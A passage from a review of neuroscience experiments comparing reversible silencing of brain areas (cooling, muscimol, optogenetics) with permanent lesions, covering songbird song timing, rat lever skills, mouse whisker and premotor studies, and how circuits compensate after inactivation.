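Grayson and colleagues used engineered receptors in the monkey amygdala. These receptors can silence a large or deep area without a light source, but they act over minutes to hours and may reduce activity rather than abolish it.

None of these methods has a fixed limit on how many times an experimenter can silence an area in one animal. But Milczarek and Vann (2020), in *The retrosplenial cortex and long-term spatial memory*, caution that researchers can usually test only a limited number of inactivations, and that an inactivation may affect later learning.

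| Method | Onset | Duration | Volume affected | Passing fibres | Repetition in one animal | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Several minutes | While coolant flows; firing can take up to an hour to recover | About 2 mm around a plate at 0 °C, plus a partly affected rim | Probably conduct unless very cold | Suits repeated sessions at short intervals | Slonina and colleagues (timing); Volgushev and colleagues (volume, fibres); Cooke and colleagues (repetition) |
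| Injected drugs | Minutes | Up to several days | Changes as the drug spreads | Muscimol spares them; lidocaine blocks them | Possible, but the volume varies between sessions | Slonina and colleagues (timing); Cooke and colleagues (volume, repetition) |
| Light | Milliseconds | Milliseconds to hours | About 1 mm around the beam | Mostly spared; some proteins can make axons fire | Can alternate with normal trials in a session | Slonina and colleagues (timing, repetition); Li and colleagues (volume, fibres) |
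| Engineered receptors | Minutes | Up to hours | Wherever the drug reaches neurons with the receptor | Spared if they lack the receptor | Restricted number of sessions | Slonina and colleagues (timing, volume); Milczarek and Vann (repetition) |

The table's entries on passing fibres for drugs and engineered receptors follow from where each method acts.

### Cooling loops in cats

In 1999, Lomber, Payne and Horel described the cryoloop, an implantable cooling loop based on a device that Horel had developed for monkeys. A pump sends chilled methanol through steel tubing shaped to fit the surface of the cortex or the inside of a fold. Cooke and colleagues report that loops are about 4 to 10 millimetres long and that some cats have carried six. A loop inside a fold cools the cortex on both sides. The standard device also measures the temperature of the tubing rather than the cortex, which adds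 to the uncertainty about how much tissue is silent. Cooke and colleagues built a silicone alternative that insulates one side and uses a thermometer in the cortex to control the flow. It can cool the tissue to 20 °C in under three minutes.

In a cooling-loop experiment, researchers test the animal while the cortex is warm (control), while coolant flows (deactivation), and after the cortex has returned to body temperature (rewarming). In one cat experiment, researchers recorded responses to visual stimuli in all three phases from neurons in the cortex of the anterior ectosylvian sulcus and in the superior colliculus. During cooling, a cortical neuron stopped firing and a neuron in the colliculus responded more weakly, although the researchers had cooled only the cortex.

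In behavioural experiments, rewarming the cortex helps rule out fatigue and loss of interest in the reward as causes of poor performance during cooling, because neither should disappear when the cortex warms up. If performance stays low after rewarming, the animal may have tired or the cooling may have injured the tissue.

Cooling different areas provides a further control. In the studies that Slonina and colleagues summarise, cats became much worse at locating sounds when experimenters cooled the posterior auditory field, but could still discriminate modulated sounds. Cooling the anterior auditory field impaired discrimination and spared localisation. The sensation of cold cannot easily explain this double dissociation, since both procedures cool the brain, but an effect on connected areas could.

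Slonina and colleagues also describe an experiment that shows why the size of the cooled area matters. Researchers had attributed a large loss of sound localisation to primary auditory cortex, but inactivations aimed at that area often included the neighbouring dorsal zone. Experimenters reproduced the full deficit only when they inactivated both regions.

### Slowing a circuit with mild cooling

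Cooling a brain area by only a few degrees can test whether it controls the timing of a behaviour. In *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, Long and Fee (2008) used this method in zebra finches, which repeat a song motif lasting half a second to a second. The forebrain area HVC sends signals to another, RA, which projects to the motor neurons that control the vocal organ. Long and Fee reasoned that if activity within one of these areas sets the pace of the song, cooling that area should slow the song.

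Researchers placed a small electric cooling device over HVC on both sides of the brain. Song slowed in all ten birds, by 16.9 to 44.9 per cent, but its sounds changed very little. Over the first 6.5 °C of cooling, motifs lengthened by an average of 2.83 per cent per degree. At that rate, 6.5 °C of cooling would lengthen an 800-millisecond motif by about 150 milliseconds.

Details within a syllable, the intervals between the starts of syllables and the intervals between motifs all stretched by roughly 3 per cent per degree of cooling. This is evidence against a separate clock outside HVC, for instance in the circuits that control breathing, that starts each syllable. With such a clock, cooling HVC might have stretched the syllables, but the intervals between their starts should have stayed the same.

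Cooling RA by as much as 10 °C had no detectable effect on the song's timing once Long and Fee corrected for the slight cooling of HVC that the procedure also caused. The cooling did affect RA, since in anaesthetised birds its neurons' spontaneous firing fell to less than half the normal rate, while bursts driven by HVC continued. This suggests that the song's tempo is set outside RA. It does not show that the bird can sing without RA, which carries HVC's signals to the vocal motor neurons. Similarly, the slowing caused by cooling HVC does not show what would happen to the song if HVC fell silent.

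HVC neurons that project to RA each fire one burst of about 6 milliseconds per motif, and different neurons fire at different moments. Long and Fee propose that these neurons form chains in which each group triggers the next, and that cold adds a small delay at every step. Long and Fee do not rule out a slower loop through the brainstem and thalamus linking the end of one syllable to the start of the next. Otchy and colleagues' simulated chain also slowed when it lost an outside input, so a slower sequence alone does not prove a local cause. The comparison with RA makes a local cause more likely, though Long and Fee did not cool every area that sends signals to HVC.

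Stronger cooling can disrupt the sequence. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* reports that syllables stretched in seven male canaries when HVC was cooled by up to 5 °C. With further cooling, many complex syllables broke into shorter pieces. Slowing a single chain would not obviously break syllables, so the result makes interactions with other parts of the song pathway more plausible, at least in canaries.

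### The case for reversible methods

Stephen Lomber compared reversible methods with permanent lesions in *The advantages and limitations of permanent or reversible deactivation techniques* (1999). A major advantage of reversible methods is that each animal can serve as its own control. Two cats may differ in training, anatomy and hearing, and comparing a lesioned cat with an intact one includes all these differences. Comparing the same cat before, during and after cooling removes most of them. The experimenter can also wait until the animal has recovered from surgery before silencing anything, whereas a lesion experiment starts with the injury.

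The other advantage is that the animal has little time to compensate. Payne, Lomber and colleagues (1996), in *Reversible deactivation of cerebral network components*, write that plasticity in the cerebral network tends to minimise the deficits caused by lesions. Permanent damage can also make connected neurons degenerate, as happens in the auditory thalamus after the loss of primary auditory cortex. A few minutes of cooling largely avoids these changes. Slonina and colleagues therefore think that temporary methods show more clearly what an area normally contributes, including functions that other circuits could eventually take over.

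This advantage depends on how long and how often the experimenter silences the area. Some drugs act for days, which leaves time for homeostatic recovery, and existing connections may compensate even within a trial. Rewards can also encourage relearning. If an animal can feel the cold or see the light, it may learn a different strategy for whenever the area is off. Slonina and colleagues discuss giving rewards at random, or on every silenced trial, which gives the animal less opportunity to learn which alternative works. But an animal that notices the change in reward may respond differently for that reason alone, and the experimenter could mistake this for a deficit.

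### Where the deficit arises

Neither advantage lets the experimenter determine whether the deficit arises in the silenced area or in a circuit downstream. In the cat recording, cooling the cortex weakened responses in the colliculus, and rewarming it would restore its input to the colliculus. A behavioural deficit due to the colliculus would therefore appear and disappear as the cortex was cooled and rewarmed, just like one due to the cortex. Likewise, in the worked example, silencing A stops B and restoring A restarts it, whether A provides information about the cue or only tonic drive.

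Because silencing is brief, it limits compensation but also prevents connected circuits from recovering from the sudden loss of input. Milczarek and Vann warn that temporary inactivation may therefore reveal interference across a network rather than how the network normally works. In The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, Giulio Tononi similarly says that acute manipulations can "produce effects at a distance". For example, Li and colleagues cite experiments in which inactivating the thalamus made cortical activity collapse rapidly. In cats, cooling an area in one hemisphere causes neglect and then cooling the other hemisphere relieves it, so the initial deficit cannot simply reflect the loss of what the first area computes.

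Slonina and colleagues suggest that when silencing is incomplete, downstream areas may still respond to the remaining activity as if it were a valid signal, even when it no longer carries information about the stimulus. The animal would then act on a misleading signal, which might impair it more than having no signal at all.

Li and colleagues recommend using measurements of activity throughout the circuit to interpret behavioural effects. If activity in a downstream area stays normal while the animal fails the task, an off-target effect in that area is unlikely. But if activity there falls, the recording cannot show whether the area has lost information or only excitation, since losing either can make its neurons fire less.

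## Comparing sudden silencing with permanent lesions on the same behaviour

If an animal fails a task while a brain area is silenced, but performs normally some days after losing the same area, downstream circuits may have recovered from the loss of input, or the animal may have practised and learned to do the task another way. To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs a behaviour that animals don't practise in the course of normal activity. Monkeys recovering from surgery move their eyes all day, so an experimenter can't prevent them from practising saccades. Otchy and colleagues therefore chose two learned skills that animals use only in particular circumstances: a timed lever press in rats and the courtship song of zebra finches.

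### A timed lever press in rats

Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015) reports that Bence Ölveczky, who led the rat experiments, had assumed like nearly all other scientists that learned movements originate in the motor cortex. Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing* by training rats to press a lever twice for water, with 700 milliseconds between the presses. Each rat developed its own precise pattern of paw movements to fill the interval. The task requires accurate timing but no dexterity, which the researchers deliberately excluded because the motor cortex has an established role in dexterous control.

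Kawai and colleagues then destroyed the rats' motor cortex and kept them away from the lever for 5 to 10 days. On the first day back, the rats made the same idiosyncratic movements as before. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training never acquired the stereotyped movements. In lecture slides on the experiment, Ölveczky (2015) compares how 11 such rats and 15 intact ones learned. The researchers conclude that the motor cortex "tutors" circuits below the cortex, which can later execute the skill without it.

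Each rat kept its own movement pattern, which is evidence against relearning. The rats had no chance to practise, and a rat that had to relearn the task might well have settled on different movements.

Otchy and colleagues then silenced the motor cortex in five trained rats. They injected muscimol into the forelimb area opposite the paw each rat mainly used and tested the rats 90 minutes later. Sessions lasted only ten minutes, to give the rats little opportunity to compensate, and muscimol sessions alternated with saline sessions. A trial counted as successful if the interval was within 20 per cent of the target, or 560 to 840 milliseconds for a target of 700. Muscimol sharply reduced the proportion of successful trials and disrupted the paw movements, while saline had no effect. When two of the rats received two and four times the usual volume, they made only a few single presses and earned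 no rewards.

Muscimol did more harm than the lesions, although it probably affected less tissue. The lesions were larger than 23 cubic millimetres, whereas earlier studies with larger doses of muscimol had found affected volumes of about 4 to 14 cubic millimetres. In one rat that received both treatments, a low concentration of muscimol disrupted performance. The researchers later removed its motor cortex, and ten days after that it pressed the lever as well as ever.

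That rat provides the only direct comparison within one animal. For the group, Otchy and colleagues compared the muscimol sessions with data from Kawai's rats in their second week of training after the lesion, when those rats had already practised again. But that practice probably doesn't explain the difference, given how Kawai's rats performed on their first day back.

In five more rats, the researchers excited the motor cortex instead of silencing it. They gave its neurons a light-sensitive protein and switched on a light at the first lever press in about 30 per cent of trials. The light caused no visible movement in resting rats, but it reduced success when it lasted one second and, to a lesser degree, when it lasted 50 milliseconds. Abnormal signals from the motor cortex can therefore disrupt a skill that rats can perform without it.

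An off-target effect explains these results well, but Otchy and colleagues did not record from any downstream circuit in the rats, and did not yet know which circuits executed the skill. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, narrowed down the candidates by studying the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that receives signals from both the motor cortex and the thalamus. When they silenced the thalamic neurons that project to the striatum, trained rats lost the skill, reverted to the lever pressing typical of their species and could not relearn the task. Silencing the equivalent neurons in the motor cortex prevented learning but did not affect a skill the rats already had. Unless the striatum had adjusted to the loss of cortical input before the test, the muscimol in the earlier experiment must have disrupted the skill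 through another target of the motor cortex, such as the brainstem or spinal cord.

### Song in zebra finches

The circuits for song are much better known, so Otchy and colleagues could look for the downstream effect directly. They targeted Nif, which excites HVC, the area whose temperature affects the tempo of song. In five birds they destroyed all of Nif on both sides with a toxin. These birds began to sing again two days later, and their songs closely resembled the originals. In another five birds they silenced Nif with muscimol. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs broke down into variable, unstructured sounds like the early vocalisations of young birds.

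The researchers compared songs by measuring how long each syllable lasted and how noise-like it was, and plotting how often each combination occurred. They calculated the Wasserstein distance between these distributions, which is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one into the other. Muscimol in Nif greatly increased the distance from a bird's normal song. After a lesion, the distance did not change significantly on any of the days analysed, although five birds are too few to exclude a small effect.

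Only the sounds of the song recovered fully. Birds with lesions on both sides still sang significantly more slowly than before throughout the first week, although Otchy and colleagues describe the recovery as full.

Muscimol injected into Nif might have disrupted song by spreading to nearby HVC. To test this, the researchers injected the same dose 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres above Nif, closer to HVC, in five birds, and their songs did not change. In two birds, a third of the dose injected into Nif disrupted song about as much as the full dose.

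Birds usually stay silent for a day or two after surgery, which is when the researchers expected HVC to be recovering. They therefore implanted electrodes in 11 birds and waited until the birds were singing normally again before destroying Nif on one side by passing a current through one electrode. Other electrodes recorded HVC on the same side. The lesion removed more than 80 per cent of Nif in only four of the birds, and most of the analysis uses those four.

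Spontaneous firing in HVC fell steeply at once, then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours. If the recovery is exponential, a fraction e^(−t/3.4) of the loss remains after t hours, or about 3 per cent after 12 hours. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. From the second day, their songs no longer differed significantly from those before the lesion. The pattern of HVC activity during song did not return to within its normal drift until the third day.

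The seven birds with smaller lesions help test whether the current itself disturbed HVC, because they received the same current. Across all 11 birds, the more of Nif the current had destroyed, the less HVC's activity during song resembled its earlier pattern (R = −0.91) and the weaker that activity was (R = −0.87). This is strong evidence that the loss of input from Nif caused the change.

### The homeostatic model

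In the simulated chain that Otchy and colleagues used to explain the recovery, 1,200 neurons form 80 groups of 15, and every neuron in a group excites all the neurons in the next. The voltage V of each neuron follows

C dV/dt = g(V₀ − V) + I_chain + I_Nif + noise

where C is the neuron's capacitance, g is the conductance through which current leaks out, and V₀ is the resting voltage of −60 millivolts. I_chain is the input from the previous group and I_Nif the input from Nif. A neuron fires a burst when V reaches −50 millivolts. Nif's average input, divided by g, raises the voltage by about 1 millivolt, a tenth of the distance from rest to threshold. Many neurons depend on that millivolt, because the input from the rest of the chain only just suffices.

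After each simulated song, the threshold falls by one thousandth of a millivolt in any neuron that stayed silent and rises in any neuron that fired too much. Over several thousand songs, the sequence regains its speed and again reaches the end of the chain. The model implies that songs should at first be slow and break off early, and the birds with lesions on one side showed both changes. But the simulated neurons readjust only after each song, so the model cannot show whether a bird would recover over time without singing.

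| Step in the argument | Rats, motor cortex | Zebra finches, Nif |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden silencing disrupts the skill | Measured in 5 rats | Measured in 5 birds |
| The skill survives a lesion | Measured from 5 to 10 days afterwards | Measured from 2 days afterwards, but with a slower tempo |
| A fresh lesion disrupts the skill | Not tested | Measured in 4 birds with lesions on one side |
| Downstream activity falls after a lesion, then recovers | Inferred | Measured in the same 4 birds |
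| Muscimol disturbs downstream activity | Inferred | Inferred from the song |
| Homeostatic recovery restores the skill | Inferred | Inferred, and shown to be possible in a simulation |

Even in the birds, Otchy and colleagues recorded HVC after lesions but not under muscimol. They infer that muscimol had a similar effect because syllable length in the birds given muscimol varied much as it does in birds that have lost HVC.

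### Object detection in mice

Hong, Lacefield and colleagues (2018), in *Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex*, made the same comparison for a sense instead of a skill, and varied the delay before the animals' first test. Barrel cortex is the part of a rodent's cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers. The researchers trained mice in the dark to hold down a lever while a pole moved either within reach of a single whisker or away from it. A mouse that felt the pole had to release the lever to receive water.

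Silencing barrel cortex with light removed about 95 per cent of its excitatory neurons' spikes. The ten mice in this experiment did worse, though still better than chance, partly because they moved the whisker less vigorously and more often failed to touch the pole. They also needed a stronger touch before they responded, so they had a sensory deficit as well as a motor one.

Hong and colleagues then removed barrel cortex on the side that served the whisker in 11 trained mice. One day later the mice had a similar partial deficit, but by their second session they performed as well as before the lesion. Trimming the whisker reduced their performance to chance, so they had not switched to a different sense. Later removal of barrel cortex on the other side did no further harm, so that side had not taken over.

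If the mice recovered with a time constant of a few hours, as the finches did, they should recover after a few days of rest. To test this, the researchers waited three days after the lesion before first testing another eight mice. These mice were still impaired in their first session, and recovered more gradually over later sessions than the mice first tested after a day. Three days of rest were not enough for recovery, and early experience of the task made recovery faster.

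"Relearning" is not a perfect description of these mice's recovery. Ryan, Laughton and colleagues (2022), in *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance*, say the mice relearned the task in a day. Hong and colleagues doubt that the mice learned it from scratch using new circuits, because performance jumped between the first and second sessions and did not improve gradually within the first. The experience may instead have triggered a readjustment in a circuit that already supported the task. The striatum is one candidate, since eight mice whose lesions also damaged it did not recover, though that damage could also have impaired them directly.

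Other mice lost barrel cortex before they had learned to detect the pole. Nine of 14 learned the task, compared with 11 of 17 intact mice, and the two groups needed a similar number of sessions. Kawai and colleagues found the opposite for the motor cortex, which rats needed in order to learn their task but not to perform it.

### Why the rats and birds needed no practice

Kawai's rats recovered without access to the lever, while Hong's mice recovered only after returning to their task. The schedule may explain part of the difference. The rats waited at least five days and the mice at most three, so a slow passive recovery might have finished in the rats but not in the mice. But if recovery were passive, the mice that rested for three days should have been better off than those that rested for one, and the three-day group took longer to recover. The studies also differ in species, brain area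 and task, and Hong and colleagues leave open whether sensory and motor systems recover in different ways.

They also question the contrast itself, writing that it was unclear in the songbird study whether recovery was spontaneous or required some attempts at singing, even failed ones. This doubt applies to the four recorded birds, which sang within hours of the lesion, but less to the five birds with toxin lesions, which had not sung for two days and produced nearly normal songs as soon as they began. Even in the recorded birds, the pattern of HVC activity recovered mainly overnight, when they were not singing, although the strength of that activity recovered during the day. The evidence for recovery without practice is therefore fairly good in finches, but the best behavioural evidence comes from birds in which nobody recorded HVC.

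### Deficits that last

Some functions of the same cortical areas do not recover, at least within the period tested. Ryan and colleagues used a laser to destroy a region of barrel cortex no larger than one or two barrels, the small columns that each serve mainly one whisker. Each lesion contained roughly 10,000 neurons. Because the laser worked through a window implanted in the skull weeks earlier, most mice could perform their task within 5 to 30 minutes of the damage. The experiment could therefore measure both the acute effect and performance over the following days.

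One group of mice had to lick for water when a pole appeared in a near position but not when it appeared in a far one. The whisker could reach both positions. These mice did worse for several days after the lesion, although they moved the whisker as before. They could immediately detect with high accuracy whether a pole was present. Mice trained only on detection showed a small, brief decline, even in a harder version that required them to lick on one of two sides after a delay.

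A general disturbance is unlikely, because it should have affected detection too. Such a small lesion also removes little of the steady input that barrel cortex sends elsewhere. The simplest explanation is that the destroyed columns supplied information about where the pole was. Ryan and colleagues call the loss permanent, but they followed the mice for days rather than months. Neighbouring columns may also have sent misleading signals, as can happen when silencing is incomplete.

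Larger lesions can also have lasting effects. Chaudhary and Rema trained rats to jump across a gap in the dark and removed their barrel cortex on one side. A week after surgery, long after Hong's mice had recovered, the widest gap the rats could cross using the whiskers that served the removed cortex was 3 to 4 centimetres narrower than before.

A difficult task can survive the loss of sensory cortex. In *A rapid whisker-based decision underlying skilled locomotion in mice* (Warren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), mice ran on a wheel towards obstacles of varying height. In the dark, they used their whiskers to decide within a few hundredths of a second whether to lengthen or shorten a step. Lesions of barrel cortex had little effect on this, even though the mice must register where the obstacle is. Location discrimination may depend on barrel cortex because the mouse has to connect a position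 with an arbitrary response, or because it has only one whisker to judge by. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

The motor cortex seems to matter more for flexibility than for the movements themselves. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) trained rats to perform sequences of three movements. In one task the rats repeated a single sequence until it was automatic, and in another they followed visual cues that specified a sequence. Lesions of the motor cortex impaired the cued sequences. An automatic sequence survived if the rat had learned it in isolation, as in Kawai's experiment, but not if the rat had practised it alongside the cued task.

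A silencing study that appeared a week before Otchy and colleagues' paper also limits how far Kawai's result extends. In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, Guo and colleagues (2015) trained mice to reach for a food pellet, grasp it and bring it to the mouth, and inhibited the cortex with light. They concluded that cortical activity is both necessary and sufficient for the skill. They chose light because it "minimizes compensation", the usual argument for silencing over lesions. A peer review of their paper pointed to the controversy that Kawai's paper had raised.

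The claim of sufficiency rests on the finding that trained, hungry mice made a normal reach when the light went off, even without a cue or a pellet. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a stored motor programme triggered by the rebound in cortical firing, but the rebound could also have triggered a programme stored below the cortex. The claim of necessity is vulnerable to the off-target problem because the inhibition was brief. It may still be correct, because grasping a pellet requires the dexterity that Kawai and colleagues had kept out of their task. The two papers differ in both method and task, so their disagreement is poor evidence about which method misleads.

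### Which method misleads

The best evidence for the idea that silencing overstates an area's role comes from the finches. The sudden loss of Nif disrupted activity in HVC, and the song recovered as that activity did. The birds could then sing their own songs without Nif, though at a slower tempo. Otchy and colleagues extend the explanation to the rats, for which there is only behavioural evidence. It is still the simplest explanation for why a small injection or a brief flash of light disrupts a skill that survives a much larger lesion.

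Evidence that lesions understate an area's role comes mainly from Hong's mice. If a mouse must be re-exposed to the task before it can perform it without barrel cortex, it may have relied on barrel cortex before the lesion. An experimenter who gave the mice a week to recover and then a few warm-up sessions would have recorded no deficit and concluded that the area plays no part. Hong and colleagues are inclined to attribute the deficit to disruption of connected structures, because it was incomplete and disappeared suddenly. Their three-day group shows that such disruption, if it was the cause, does not wear off with time alone.

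Studies of auditory cortex show a similar mismatch. Otchy and colleagues cite *Role of mammalian auditory cortex in the perception of elementary sound properties* (2001), by Talwar, Musial and Gerstein, among the studies suggesting that permanent lesions often do far less harm than temporary inactivation. The Sur lab's *Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex* (2019), a set of journal club slides on Hong's paper, compares the muscimol experiment of Talwar and colleagues with ablation studies in which animals that had lost auditory cortex on both sides could still tell simple pitches apart. The slides offer two explanations for such conflicts, compensation after the lesion and off-target disruption during silencing. The mismatch fits both equally well, so to choose between them an experimenter would have to control practice after the lesion, as Hong and Kawai did,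 or record downstream, as Otchy did in the birds.

The dispute is also about what counts as a role. Otchy and colleagues infer from the lesions that the motor cortex and Nif can influence these skills but do not do so under normal conditions, which would make them permissive. The lesions do not quite establish this, because the missing area could have contributed to the skill even if the remaining circuits can perform it alone. The rats' unchanged movements make it likely that circuits outside the motor cortex already held the pattern, but the motor cortex could also have held it and helped to guide the paw before the lesion.

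In their work on detection, Hong and colleagues recorded from barrel cortex but not from the striatum or the other structures below the cortex that they suspect were disrupted. Recordings there could help distinguish homeostatic recovery from relearning. If firing in those structures had returned to normal by the third day and the mice still failed in their first session, relearning would be the better explanation, and the lesion would have hidden a real contribution from barrel cortex. If firing returned to normal only after the mice had felt the pole again, recovery from the disruption would itself have depended on practice, making homeostatic recovery hard to distinguish from relearning.

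## Compensation during silencing experiments, from one trial to several days

Some circuits can compensate during a silencing experiment, although experimenters often choose silencing over a lesion because they expect it to leave the brain too little time to do so. Mouse premotor cortex can recover from a brief silencing within the same trial. In other experiments, animals regained an impaired ability over minutes or days while the experimenter kept silencing the same area. Averaging results over a whole session or a week of sessions can therefore hide a contribution that was obvious in the first few trials.

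### Recovery within a single trial

The fastest example of compensation comes from the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a premotor area in which mice prepare to lick. A mouse feels a pole with its whiskers, waits for one to two seconds, and then licks left or right depending on where the pole was. During the delay, many ALM neurons fire more before licks in one direction than in the other, a difference called selectivity. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used light to silence ALM in one hemisphere during part of the delay. Selectivity disappeared on that side but returned after the light went off, before the mouse had to lick.

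The silenced neurons might have rebuilt the plan themselves or received it from elsewhere. When the researchers silenced both hemispheres at once, selectivity did not return. Guo, Inagaki and colleagues (2017) add in *Maintenance of persistent activity in a frontal thalamocortical loop* that the mice then licked in a random direction, but ALM activity on each trial still predicted that direction. So ALM could still prepare a movement after the light went off, but it had lost the information about which movement was correct. After one-sided silencing, the intact hemisphere supplies that information.

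The researchers also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres, in seven of the 19 mice in their published data set. Each hemisphere could still maintain its preparatory activity, so neither needs the other to hold a plan. This duplication of information across two areas is called redundancy, and the callosum is probably the route through which one copy restores the other.

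Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, silenced one side in 27 mice while recording from both. By the end of the delay, selectivity had returned to an average of 2.24 spikes per second, compared with 2.87 on normal trials. The mice chose correctly on 77 per cent of silenced trials and 84 per cent of normal ones.

Individual mice varied widely around these averages. In some, each hemisphere kept its selectivity while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left ALM abolished selectivity on the right, whereas silencing the right had little effect on the left. Chen and colleagues define a hemisphere's "modularity" as the fraction of its selectivity that survives while the other hemisphere is silenced. The more modular the undisturbed hemisphere, the better the plan and the behaviour recovered. In mice whose right ALM depended on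 the left, selectivity did not return after the researchers silenced the left.

Fast compensation therefore requires a duplicate that keeps working when the original fails. An experimenter who silenced the left ALM might call it dispensable in one mouse and essential in another, although both mice normally held the plan in both hemispheres. The dependence on the left ALM came at least partly from the task. The pole stood on the mouse's right, and touch signals from that side go mainly to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right ALM became dominant.

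A hemisphere that was completely independent could not help its neighbour recover. Chen and colleagues propose that the influence of one hemisphere on the other depends on how strong the receiving hemisphere's own signal is. They fitted a simple model to normal trials:

X(t+1) = αX(t) + βY(t)

X is the choice signal in one hemisphere, and its sign gives the direction of the planned lick. Y is the choice signal in the other hemisphere. The coefficient α sets how much of X carries over from one moment to the next, and β sets how much the other hemisphere influences X. The value of β could differ depending on whether X was weak or strong, and in the fitted model the other hemisphere had more influence when X was weak.

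Silencing brings X, the signal in the silenced hemisphere, close to zero. Once the light goes off, the next value of X comes almost entirely from βY, the input from the intact hemisphere, so the silenced hemisphere takes on the intact one's plan. The intact hemisphere still has a strong signal, so losing input from the silenced side barely changes it. To test this account, the researchers silenced one hemisphere late in the delay. The other hemisphere lost more of its selectivity if its signal had been weak just before the silencing than if it had been strong.

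They also trained artificial networks of two connected modules on the task. Under certain conditions, including weak initial connections between the modules, the networks developed similar gating and recovered from one-sided silencing that had not been part of their training. The networks recovered without any change to their connections, as some language models do when researchers disable a component. How neurons in the mouse produce the gating is still unknown.

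Even ALM cannot compensate for the loss of every input. When Guo, Inagaki and colleagues silenced the part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with ALM, ALM's firing fell to 6 per cent of normal within about a tenth of a second. Silencing the ALM in the opposite hemisphere, anatomically the strongest input, barely changed the voltage of ALM neurons.

Such a collapse could mean that the thalamus supplies only tonic drive, but results with weaker light suggest that it may contribute to the content of the plan. When the light was a twentieth as strong, 32 of the 83 ALM neurons whose firing rates changed fired more, and selectivity fell even in some neurons whose average rate stayed the same. A uniform loss of drive would not have these mixed effects. But Guo, Inagaki and colleagues could not rule out a circuit in which unspecific thalamic input supports selectivity because ALM neurons respond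 to it nonlinearly.

### Deficits that fade within a session

Compensation over minutes can reverse the conclusion of an experiment. Weeks after receiving a shock, rodents still remember where it happened, and lesions of the hippocampus at that stage do not abolish the memory. This suggested that the hippocampus is needed only for recent memories. In *Dynamics of retrieval strategies for remote memories*, Goshen, Brodsky and colleagues (2011) used light to silence the hippocampus of mice during recall, and the mice no longer showed the old fear. When they silenced it for longer, to match the duration of a drug's effect, the mice did recall the shock. The area and the method were the same, so the duration of silencing must explain the difference.

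Goshen and colleagues think that recall normally depends on the hippocampus but can shift to other structures. O'Sullivan, Weible and Wehr (2019), in *Auditory Cortex Contributes to Discrimination of Pure Tones*, cite their study as evidence that an intact structure can be critical for a function even though other pathways can perform it adequately. But an off-target effect that wore off within minutes would produce the same result. The sudden loss of hippocampal input could disturb cortex that stores the memory, and recall could return as that cortex recovered.

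Deficits can also fade in monkeys. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination and decision confidence, but only transiently* (2018), Fetsch, Odean and colleagues silenced small groups of neurons in MT, an area that responds to visual motion. This biased the monkeys' judgements of which way a pattern was moving, but the bias weakened over tens of minutes in each session. Silencing also had little effect when both the silencing and the moving pattern lasted longer than about a third of a second, which suggests that some compensation occurred within the trial.

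In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two timescales*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in parietal cortex. They silenced one side with drugs and engineered receptors, which biased the monkeys' decisions. The bias faded quickly within a session and more gradually across sessions, even though the neurons remained inactivated. Without evidence of continued inactivation, the bias could have faded because the silencing had worn off.

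Chen and colleagues suggest that redundant modules may explain why some brief manipulations, including the one in MT, have so little effect on behaviour. Redundancy would explain a deficit that is small from the start, but not one that starts large and shrinks over tens of minutes, because existing connections could have taken over in the first trial. A gradual recovery suggests that something changed in the meantime, such as the weight that downstream circuits give to signals from the silenced neurons.

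### A deficit that lasts through four hours of silencing

O'Sullivan and colleagues found a deficit that did not fade in this way. They trained mice to lick at one port after a 4-kilohertz tone and at another after a 13-kilohertz tone. In nine mice, they used light to silence auditory cortex on both sides during the tone, on a random tenth of trials. Accuracy fell from 90 to 75 per cent, with chance at 50. The same light had no significant effect in mice without the light-sensitive protein.

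In five other mice, the researchers destroyed much of auditory cortex by passing current through electrodes implanted before training. This required only two minutes of anaesthesia, so they could test the mice on the same day, after a median of four hours. The mice were about 96 per cent accurate both before and after the lesion, with no deficit even in the first few trials.

One explanation is that the brain takes between half a second and four hours to recover from the loss of auditory cortex. To find out how long, O'Sullivan and colleagues silenced it in alternating blocks of 20 trials in ten mice. Accuracy dropped by about 12 per cent on the first silenced trial and improved substantially on the second, but it remained below normal for the rest of the block. Accuracy improved no further in blocks of 200 trials, which lasted about 20 minutes.

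Finally, five mice waited in a cage for four hours with the silencing light on, and were then tested with it still on. Their accuracy fell from 93 to 77 per cent. The lesioned mice had gone without much of their auditory cortex for about as long and had not practised in that time either, so neither time nor practice explains why they did better than the silenced mice.

O'Sullivan and colleagues argue that this appears to rule out homeostatic recovery as the reason the lesioned mice succeeded. They suggest that injury, unlike silencing, may trigger a rapid switch to another pathway. But the prolonged silencing was also incomplete. The researchers pulsed the light 100 times a second, which only halved the neurons' spontaneous firing, from 1.8 to 0.9 spikes per second, whereas the continuous light they used on single trials reduced it from 2.3 to 0.3. Halving the input to downstream neurons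 may be too small a change to trigger homeostatic recovery, which weakens the case for ruling it out.

The lesions were also incomplete, sparing an average of 43 per cent of auditory cortex. The surviving tissue could have helped the lesioned mice. Animals in the earlier ablation studies managed without any, but they had longer to recover.

O'Sullivan and colleagues also offer a possible explanation that requires no injury signal. Auditory cortex and another circuit may both discriminate tones all the time, but the second circuit may influence the choice only when no activity arrives from the cortex. Partial silencing would then leave the choice dependent on a poor cortical signal, whereas a lesion would remove that signal and let the second circuit guide the choice. This resembles the gating in ALM, except that in ALM a weak signal allows the other hemisphere to take over.

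### Recovery over several days

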